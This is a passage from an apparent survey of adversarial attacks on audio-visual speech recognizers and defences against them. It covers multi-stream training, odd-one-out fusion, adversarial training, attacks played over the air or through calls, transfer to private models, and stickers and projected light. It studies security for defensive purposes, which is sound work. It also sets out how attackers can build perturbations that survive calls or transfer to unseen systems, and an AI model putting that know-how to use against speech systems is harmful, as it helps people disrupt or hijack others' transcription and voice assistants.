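*AD-AVSR* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later design tested on LRS2 and LRS3, uses the lip video to help score the sound and discards pairs of sound and video features that match poorly. This adds the comparison between sound and video that AV-RelScore lacks, but it also creates a new risk. If an attacker changes the lip video, the altered features could lead the recognizer to give clean sound a low score.

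### Training on damage to both streams

*Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAV2vec, a training method for handling both damaged sound and damaged video. Kim points out that there were effective methods for damaged sound but few for damaged video. CAV2vec starts from AV-HuBERT and adds a training stage with two copies of the network. The teacher copy gets clean clips, while the student copy gets damaged ones and has to reproduce the teacher's features.

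The student gets only one stream at a time in this task, and its target comes from the other. From damaged video it has to predict the teacher's features for clean sound, and from damaged sound the features for clean video:

loss = distance( student(damaged video), teacher(clean sound) ) + distance( student(damaged sound), teacher(clean video) )

The full loss also includes terms for filling in masked parts of the clip. To do well, the student has to extract whatever speech information remains in the damaged stream and represent it in a form close to the other stream's. After each update, the teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's. The whole stage takes 8 to 10 hours on four graphics cards, about 2% of the computation used for AV-HuBERT's original training.

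In training, objects, blur or noise affected 10% to 50% of the video frames, and loud noise affected 30% to 50% of the sound. Kim and colleagues then tested two kinds of visual damage that the models had not seen, hands over the mouth and pixelated faces. The results are average WERs on LRS3 over four types of noise at five levels:

| Damage to the video | AV-HuBERT | AV-HuBERT with reliability scores | CAV2vec |
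|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, blur and noise | 6.0% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Hands (new) | 6.2% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Pixelated face (new) | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.1% |

All three models' final training for transcription also included damaged clips, so CAV2vec's advantage probably comes from the extra prediction stage. Reliability scores again made almost no difference. With clean sound, WER was 1.5% for CAV2vec and 1.6% for AV-HuBERT, so most of the benefit came when the sound was noisy too.

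Most of the improvement came from training the student to predict clean features, and predicting one stream from the other added less. In a comparison with object damage, the WER was 6.2% without the prediction task, 5.3% when the student predicted the combined features of both streams, and 5.1% when it predicted one stream's features from the other.

The good results with hands and pixelation show that the training carried over to some new kinds of damage. They are weak evidence about computed attacks, because an attacker can perturb every video frame and audio sample, while the training damage left at least half of each stream untouched and so usually left clean speech nearby for context.

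### Two streams can disagree, but they can't vote

Comparing the sound with the lip video does not always reveal which one to trust. Suppose the sound favours "night" while the lips clearly close, as they do for the M in "might". The speaker may have said "might" and an attacker changed the sound, or the speaker may have said "night" and an attacker changed the video. If both attacks produce the same pair of features, no fusion rule can give the right answer in both cases. If the two attacks are also equally likely, no rule can be right more than half the time.

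The synchronization check described earlier has the same limitation, because a low score suggests an attack without showing which stream to discard. A system could refuse to transcribe clips whose streams disagree, which would stop an attacker from planting a false command but not from preventing a correct transcript.

If a model has three inputs and an attacker changes only one, the other two can override it when they agree and each carries enough information. An audio-visual speech recognizer has no obvious third input. The surrounding words can help, since "good might" is an unlikely phrase, but they come from the same two streams, and an attacker can choose a false sentence that reads naturally. A second sound encoder doesn't add an independent input either, because it receives the same perturbed recording as the first.

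Real attacks may leave other clues. A small perturbation may not imitate another word perfectly, and the encoder may turn it into features that natural speech never produces. A network could learn to recognize those features in a single stream, without any vote. As with the synchronization check, only a test against an attacker who knows about the network could show whether these clues are dependable.

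### Finding the odd one out among three inputs

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* describes a defence for models with at least three inputs. Each input has its own encoder, which stays fixed. The defence adds a detector, called the odd-one-out network, that compares the encoders' features. The detector outputs, for each input, the probability that it is under attack, as well as the probability that none is.

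The second new part is a fusion layer with four small networks. Three of them each leave out a different input, while the fourth combines all three. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the detector's probabilities:

output = o₁ · e₁ + o₂ · e₂ + o₃ · e₃ + o_none · e_all

Here o₁ is the probability that input 1 is under attack, and e₁ is the result of combining the other inputs. If the detector assigns 90% probability to an attack on the sound and 10% to no attack, the version without sound gets 90% of the weight. The attacked sound still enters through the other 10%, so the defence works best when the detector assigns the attack a probability close to 100%.

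Each round of training works as follows:

1. Run a clean clip through the model and adjust the detector towards "none".
2. For each input in turn, compute a perturbation against the whole current model, including the detector.
3. Adjust the detector to name the attacked input, and the fusion layers to give the right answer anyway.

In one of the tests, the model recognized actions in EPIC-Kitchens, a set of 39,596 clips filmed by people wearing cameras in their kitchens. The inputs were images, motion between frames, and sound. The attacker used ten steps of projected gradient descent on one input and had full knowledge of the defence. The model had to name the verb, such as "cut", from 126 choices:

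| Attacked input | Plain concatenation | Gated fusion trained on attacks | Odd-one-out defence | Model without the attacked input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 60.9% | 61.5% | – |
| Images | 0.1% | 26.0% | 48.0% | 55.8% |
| Motion | 0.2% | 35.9% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Sound | 0.1% | 21.3% | 46.5% | 53.9% |

When one of its three inputs was attacked, the plain concatenation model's accuracy collapsed, even though a model using only the two clean inputs was right at least half the time. The defence closed 76% to 79% of the gap between the attacked concatenation model's accuracy and the defended model's accuracy on clean clips. Under attack, the defended model was still 1.5 to 8 points less accurate than a model that left out the attacked input.

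The detector was essential, since accuracy under attack was 0.0% for every input when the researchers replaced its choices with random ones. The trained detector identified the attacked input 73% to 89% of the time in the kitchen clips. It was right 94% to 98% of the time in a driving test with a camera image and two depth maps, which show much more of the same information. In that test, an attack on the camera image lowered the average precision for detecting cars from 93.5% to 14.3% with plain concatenation, while the defended model reached 85.1%.

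The gated fusion in the table is the closest available comparison for reliability scoring, since both multiply features by learned weights. Even after training on attacks, gated fusion kept only 21% to 36% accuracy. AV-RelScore was trained only on ordinary damage, so there is little reason to expect it to do better, though the designs and tasks differ.

The robustness of gated fusion also depends on what the attacker knows. Against perturbations computed on a model with only one input, gated fusion reached 52% to 57% accuracy, almost as high as the odd-one-out defence at 53% to 58%. The large difference between them appeared only when the attack targeted the complete model. Plain concatenation failed in both tests, with at most 1.5% accuracy against the weaker, single-input attack.

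The main test attacked the defence with the same ten-step method used in training, so a longer search or a different objective might find changes that the detector misses. The tests also never attacked two inputs at once, which could let the attacked inputs outvote the clean one.

The formula allows a version with two streams, whose detector would choose between "sound", "lips" and "none". One result suggests that this detector might do better than chance. In the kitchen clips, detectors that compared the answers implied by each input identified the attacked one only 41% to 55% of the time, well below detectors that used the encoders' full features. The researchers attribute the difference to extra context in those features. Some of it may also come from traces of the perturbation itself, which would still be present with two streams.

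False alarms would do more harm in speech recognition, however. In the kitchen test, the detector wrongly flagged a third of the clean clips as attacked, but accuracy did not drop because the remaining inputs were good enough. A speech recognizer that wrongly discards clean sound has only the lip video to work from. At USR 2.0's error rates on LRS3, discarding clean sound in one clip out of ten would raise the WER from 0.8% to about 2.5%.

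### Training the whole model on attacks

Adversarial training doesn't need to work out which stream is under attack. It includes attacked clips in the training data, with their correct labels, so that the encoders themselves become less sensitive to perturbations. In the additive model, this reduces how far an attack can shift the scores, so that the clean stream has less false evidence to overcome. The training problem is

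minimize over the model's parameters: the largest loss an attacker can cause within the budgets for sound and video

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the model's parameters and the attacks keep changing in response to each other. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient calculations before the one that updates the model, so each update takes about 11 times the usual computation.

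Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks on event recognizers came up earlier, looked for a method that takes less computation. They divide each clip into segments, sample some of the frames in each, compute one perturbation that works for all the sampled frames, and copy it to the rest of the segment. With a fifth of the frames sampled, the ten attack steps would take about as much computation as two normal ones, though making several altered copies of each sampled frame reduces the saving. Sampling more frames made the model more robust but took longer, and beyond a certain point the extra frames helped little.

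The method also uses a curriculum that makes the training examples harder over time. Early in each cycle, the attacks take few steps and the model drops few frames and few fusion-layer units. All three increase together before the cycle starts again. This variety is meant to keep the model from learning to resist only one kind of attack. In one model, dropping 20% of both frames and units raised the defence's success rate by 3.8 points over standard adversarial training, and varying the dropped share along a smooth curve added another 1.4 points.

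Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting model on Kinetics-Sounds with their strongest attack, which had fooled eight undefended models 95.2% of the time. The three methods that used adversarial training beat the other defences by 10.9 points. The new version beat the next best by 2.28 points on average, and by 2.2 on a set of music videos. It also beat the odd-one-out defence, but that defence doesn't cover attacks that change both streams, as this one did. Because neither stream was clean, the results don't show how well adversarial training would let a model use a clean stream. The defended model had also trained on the same kind of attack used in the test, so a different attack might do more damage.

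The shortcut of sharing one perturbation across many frames may not suit speech, because speech changes too quickly. An attacker would compute a separate perturbation for each moment, so a recognizer trained only on shared perturbations might resist those and still fail against the more detailed ones. Training on full attacks would cover the detailed perturbations, but adversarial training usually makes models less accurate on clean input, so a recognizer with a WER below 1% would lose some of that accuracy on ordinary recordings.

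## Do the attacks work on live speech and on unknown recognizers?

Attacks on sound can work through the air, over internet calls and on recognizers the attacker has never seen, though the changes are often easy to hear. There seems to be no comparable evidence for attacks on lip video, alone or together with sound.

The published attacks on AVSR and lip reading took place under much easier conditions. Ma and colleagues knew the recognizer's parameters, changed the files directly and computed a separate perturbation for each clip, so they had the whole utterance before they started. FATALRead also altered prerecorded video.

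### Echoes and internet calls

When a loudspeaker plays a perturbation, the microphone records the sum of the direct sound and its many echoes. An echo that travels one metre further than the direct sound arrives about 3 milliseconds later, which is 47 samples at 16,000 samples per second. These delayed copies can cancel changes that the attacker chose sample by sample. Attackers can prepare for this by simulating many rooms while they compute the perturbation.

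Internet calls cause different problems. In *When Evil Calls*, Liu, Yu and colleagues found that popular conferencing programs interfere with attacks through lossy compression, noise suppression and random disturbances such as lost data packets. They sent ten examples of each of eight earlier attacks through a Zoom call between two laptops and passed the received sound to a speech recognition service. Six of the attacks failed every time, one worked once and one worked all ten times. The attack that always worked had to be much louder than without the call, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.4 decibels (dB) instead of 15.3 dB.

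Liu and colleagues then designed a targeted attack for calls, which succeeded ten times out of ten at 16 dB. It didn't need the recognizer's parameters, only the transcripts that the service returned for up to 1,500 trial recordings. Compression therefore stops many attacks that don't account for it, but it didn't stop this one, which was designed to survive it. The attack requires a participant to play a prepared clip into the meeting, so nobody's lips move with the hidden command. A recognizer that also used video of the speaker's mouth could reject the command because of that mismatch.

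### Speech the attacker hasn't heard yet

A live attacker doesn't know what the speaker will say. Fakih, Kanj and colleagues (2023) point out in *AudioFool* that the attacker also can't predict when the person will start speaking or how loud the perturbation will be at the microphone. Small timing errors are hard to avoid because, at 8,000 samples per second, moving the loudspeaker by 4 centimetres shifts the perturbation by one sample.

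One solution is a universal perturbation, a single sound that works on most utterances. The attacker looks for the δ that maximizes

average over x, s and a of J( F(x + a · shift(δ, s)), y )

Here x is an utterance from a training collection, y is its correct transcript, s is a random delay and a is a random loudness. The resulting perturbation can't exploit the weak points of any particular sentence, so it usually has to be stronger than one made for a single recording.

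In *AudiDoS*, Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019) played such a perturbation continuously from a separate device while people spoke single keywords. The recognizer got 78% of the words wrong, compared with 48% under random noise of the same strength, so noise alone may account for much of the damage. The attack was white-box, and the recognizer only had to choose from a fixed list of words.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tried to adapt the perturbation to the speaker. Their system uses a language model to predict the next words from the first few seconds of speech, then generates a perturbation for the following three seconds. It raised the word error rate (WER) of Wav2Vec 2.0, a sound-only recognizer, from 2% to 35.6%, with the speech 20 dB louder than the perturbation.

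That result assumes the perturbation is ready instantly, but generating one took 0.6 seconds on average. With delays of half a second or one second, the WER averaged about 18%, compared with about 13% for a universal perturbation in the same tests. These figures cover whole utterances, so errors were more frequent in the three seconds under attack. The researchers also scaled each perturbation to the loudness of speech that the person had not yet spoken, and they never played any through the air.

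*Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes *AudioShield*, a system built to protect callers from automated surveillance. It changes the speaker's voice more thoroughly by encoding the speech as a compact set of features, adding the same perturbation to the features of every utterance, and turning the result back into sound. Four commercial services got at least half of the characters wrong in 78% to 91% of the altered clips, not counting clips for which the service returned nothing.

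The researchers also played altered speech from a laptop to three voice assistants in a room. The table shows how many of ten clips the assistants transcribed with at least half of the characters wrong:

| Assistant | 10 cm away | 20 cm away | 50 cm away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Amazon Alexa | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Apple Siri | 10 | 10 | 8 |

*AudioShield* played each clip three times and counted the best result, so a single attempt would probably succeed less often. In a separate test over Zoom, the attack succeeded 80% of the time. The changes were easy to hear, and listeners gave the altered speech an average quality score of 2.9 out of 5 in the main listening test. *AudioShield* alters the voice before it reaches the call or the loudspeaker, so these results don't show what an outsider could do to someone else's live speech.

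An attacker can also cut a transcript short without changing any words. Whisper stops transcribing when it produces a special end marker, and *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) studies attacks that make Whisper produce this marker too early. Whisper-Flamingo may share this weakness because it keeps Whisper's decoder. Clean lip video would show that the person was still talking, but the recognizer would have to learn to use that information.

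### Recognizers the attacker has never seen

Many organizations take a public recognizer, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this secrecy protects against attacks. They computed untargeted perturbations on four public models, including two versions of Whisper, and tested them on privately trained versions for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The speech had about 500 times the power of the perturbation (27 dB), but the average WER still rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

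The researchers then compared two kinds of adversarial training:

| Training of the private model | WER on clean speech | WER under attack from the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

TransferBreaker trains the private model partly on perturbations computed for the public model, since these are the ones an outsider can make. It also penalizes the private model when a perturbation moves its internal features away from the public model's features for clean speech. But an attacker who knows the method can train a similar model on other recordings and use it to compute perturbations instead. In Polish and Portuguese tests of three models, this raised the WER to between 37% and 49%, compared with 17% to 33% for attacks computed on the public model.

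This is a concern for AVSR because many recognizers build on public models such as Whisper and AV-HuBERT. Someone could compute a perturbation on the public version of an audio-visual recognizer and try it on a private one, but nobody seems to have published such a test. A perturbation made on Whisper alone would be a weaker test because Whisper doesn't use lip video.

Transfer is less reliable between unrelated models. Xie and colleagues found that their attack on Wav2Vec 2.0 raised the WER of HuBERT, a similar model, from 2% to as much as 19%. Whisper-small's WER stayed within about 1.5 points of the 4% it scored on clean speech. They suggest that Whisper resists the attack because its decoder can use the surrounding words to correct local damage, and because it takes frequency features as input instead of raw samples.

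Other attacks do transfer between recognizers. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that perturbations made on Whisper-small also worked on other sizes of Whisper and on HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0 models that use CTC. *AudioShield* succeeded on 85% of clips against Whisper-large-v3. Both methods change speech features and then rebuild the sound, which may alter the speech more deeply than adding quiet noise does. The failure of Xie and colleagues' attack therefore doesn't show that Whisper resists transferred attacks in general.

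Most of this evidence concerns untargeted attacks. Forcing an unknown recognizer to output a chosen phrase is harder, but Liu and colleagues did it by repeatedly querying the service.

### From the camera to the mouth crop

A pixel-level perturbation has to survive several steps before it reaches a lip reader. If an attacker adds it before the recording is compressed, some of the fine detail may be lost. The recognizer's software then finds the face, steadies it, crops the mouth and resizes the crop.

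Resizing alone can erase a perturbation. If the mouth fills a square 192 pixels wide, the software might average each two-by-two block of pixels to make a 96-pixel crop. Changing the four pixels in a block by +4, −4, +4 and −4 leaves the average the same. Changing all four by +4 preserves the full change, but the perturbation is coarser and may be easier to see. An attacker who knows the software can design the perturbation with resizing in mind, much as Liu and colleagues designed theirs for calls.

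Head movement makes the attack harder because the crop follows the mouth, so a perturbation that stays in one place on the screen lands on a different part of the lips when the speaker's head turns. A change of frame rate can also drop or blend some of the altered frames.

Universal perturbations also exist for video. In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) computed one from still images and repeated it through each clip, so that it worked regardless of where it started. The perturbation makes neighbouring frames look less alike to a recognizer. Video compression relies on the similarity of neighbouring frames, so it may remove some of the perturbation. The attack was digital and was tested on action recognition.

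The comparison with an older method shows how much transfer can depend on a model's design. A perturbation computed on one network made another network of the same design wrong 99% of the time, even though the second had trained on different videos. Networks of other designs were wrong 59% to 67% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% without an attack. A lip reader may respond differently because it has to distinguish small mouth movements.

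### Stickers, shadows and projected light

An attacker who can't edit the video could try to change what the camera captures. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) surveys attacks that put stickers on objects or camera lenses, project patterns of light, or cast shadows. One attack fooled a classifier on images produced by one kind of camera processing but not by others, so even a physical attack can depend on the equipment.

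The closest evidence on faces comes from *Meaningful Adversarial Stickers for Face Recognition in Physical World* (Guo, Wei and colleagues, 2021), which searched for the positions and angles at which ordinary stickers would make a face recognizer misidentify the wearer. At best, the stickers worked in 87% to 98% of video frames, depending on the recognizer, while the wearers turned their heads. The search needed only the recognizer's scores, not its parameters.

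These stickers went on areas such as the cheeks and forehead, and the researchers deliberately kept them off the mouth and eyes. Cropping the video for a lip reader would remove many of them. A sticker also looks the same in every frame, which suits attacks on face recognition because the person's identity doesn't change. It might cause errors in a transcript, but it could hardly make a lip reader output a chosen sentence, because that requires different false mouth shapes from moment to moment. Projected light could change over time, but people would probably notice it moving across the speaker's mouth.

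No one seems to have published a physical attack on lip reading, but there is too little research on the subject to conclude that such an attack is impossible.

### Keeping two perturbations aligned

An attacker who changes both the audio and the video has to keep each perturbation aligned with its own stream and with the other perturbation. At 25 frames per second and a 16 kHz sampling rate, one video frame lasts as long as 640 audio samples. If the attacker optimized the two perturbations together, a shift between them can separate changes meant to act on the same speech sound. Video calls make alignment harder because delays and lost data can affect audio and video differently.

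*SoundBreak*, whose white-box attack changed only the sound, describes coordinated attacks on several inputs as technically difficult and easy to detect. Whether that is true depends on the attacker, since someone who uploads a video controls both the sound and the images, while a bystander with a loudspeaker controls neither the speaker's voice nor the camera image.

| Setting | Are the words known in advance? | What the attacker can do to the sound | What the attacker can do to the lip video |
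|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded recording | Yes | Change every sample | Change every pixel |
| Video call, attacker is the speaker | Only if scripted | Change it, with some delay | Change it, with some delay |
| Video call, attacker is another participant | Usually not | Add sound to the meeting | Nothing, without access to the speaker's device |
| Person speaking to a device | Usually not | Add sound in the room | Use visible stickers or light |

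Attacking an uploaded recording is the closest case to the experiments by Ma and colleagues. The attacker can spend hours on one clip and test it before uploading. The main obstacles are an unknown recognizer and any compression or resizing after the upload. Sound attacks have overcome similar obstacles one at a time, so a joint attack seems most plausible on uploaded recordings.

On a video call, speakers can alter their own voice and image to keep a machine from transcribing them. *AudioShield* delayed the sound by 409 milliseconds, or about ten video frames. Unless the software delayed the video equally, the lips would be visibly out of sync with the voice, and a synchronization check could flag the call. Delaying both would fix this but slow the conversation. Other participants can add sound, but it may have little effect if the service transcribes each person's microphone separately.

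When a person speaks to a device, a bystander can realistically attack only the sound, so the lip video would normally be clean. If the noise itself causes much of the damage, as it may have in the *AudiDoS* test, clean video might help the recognizer recover some of the words even if it had never trained on attacks.
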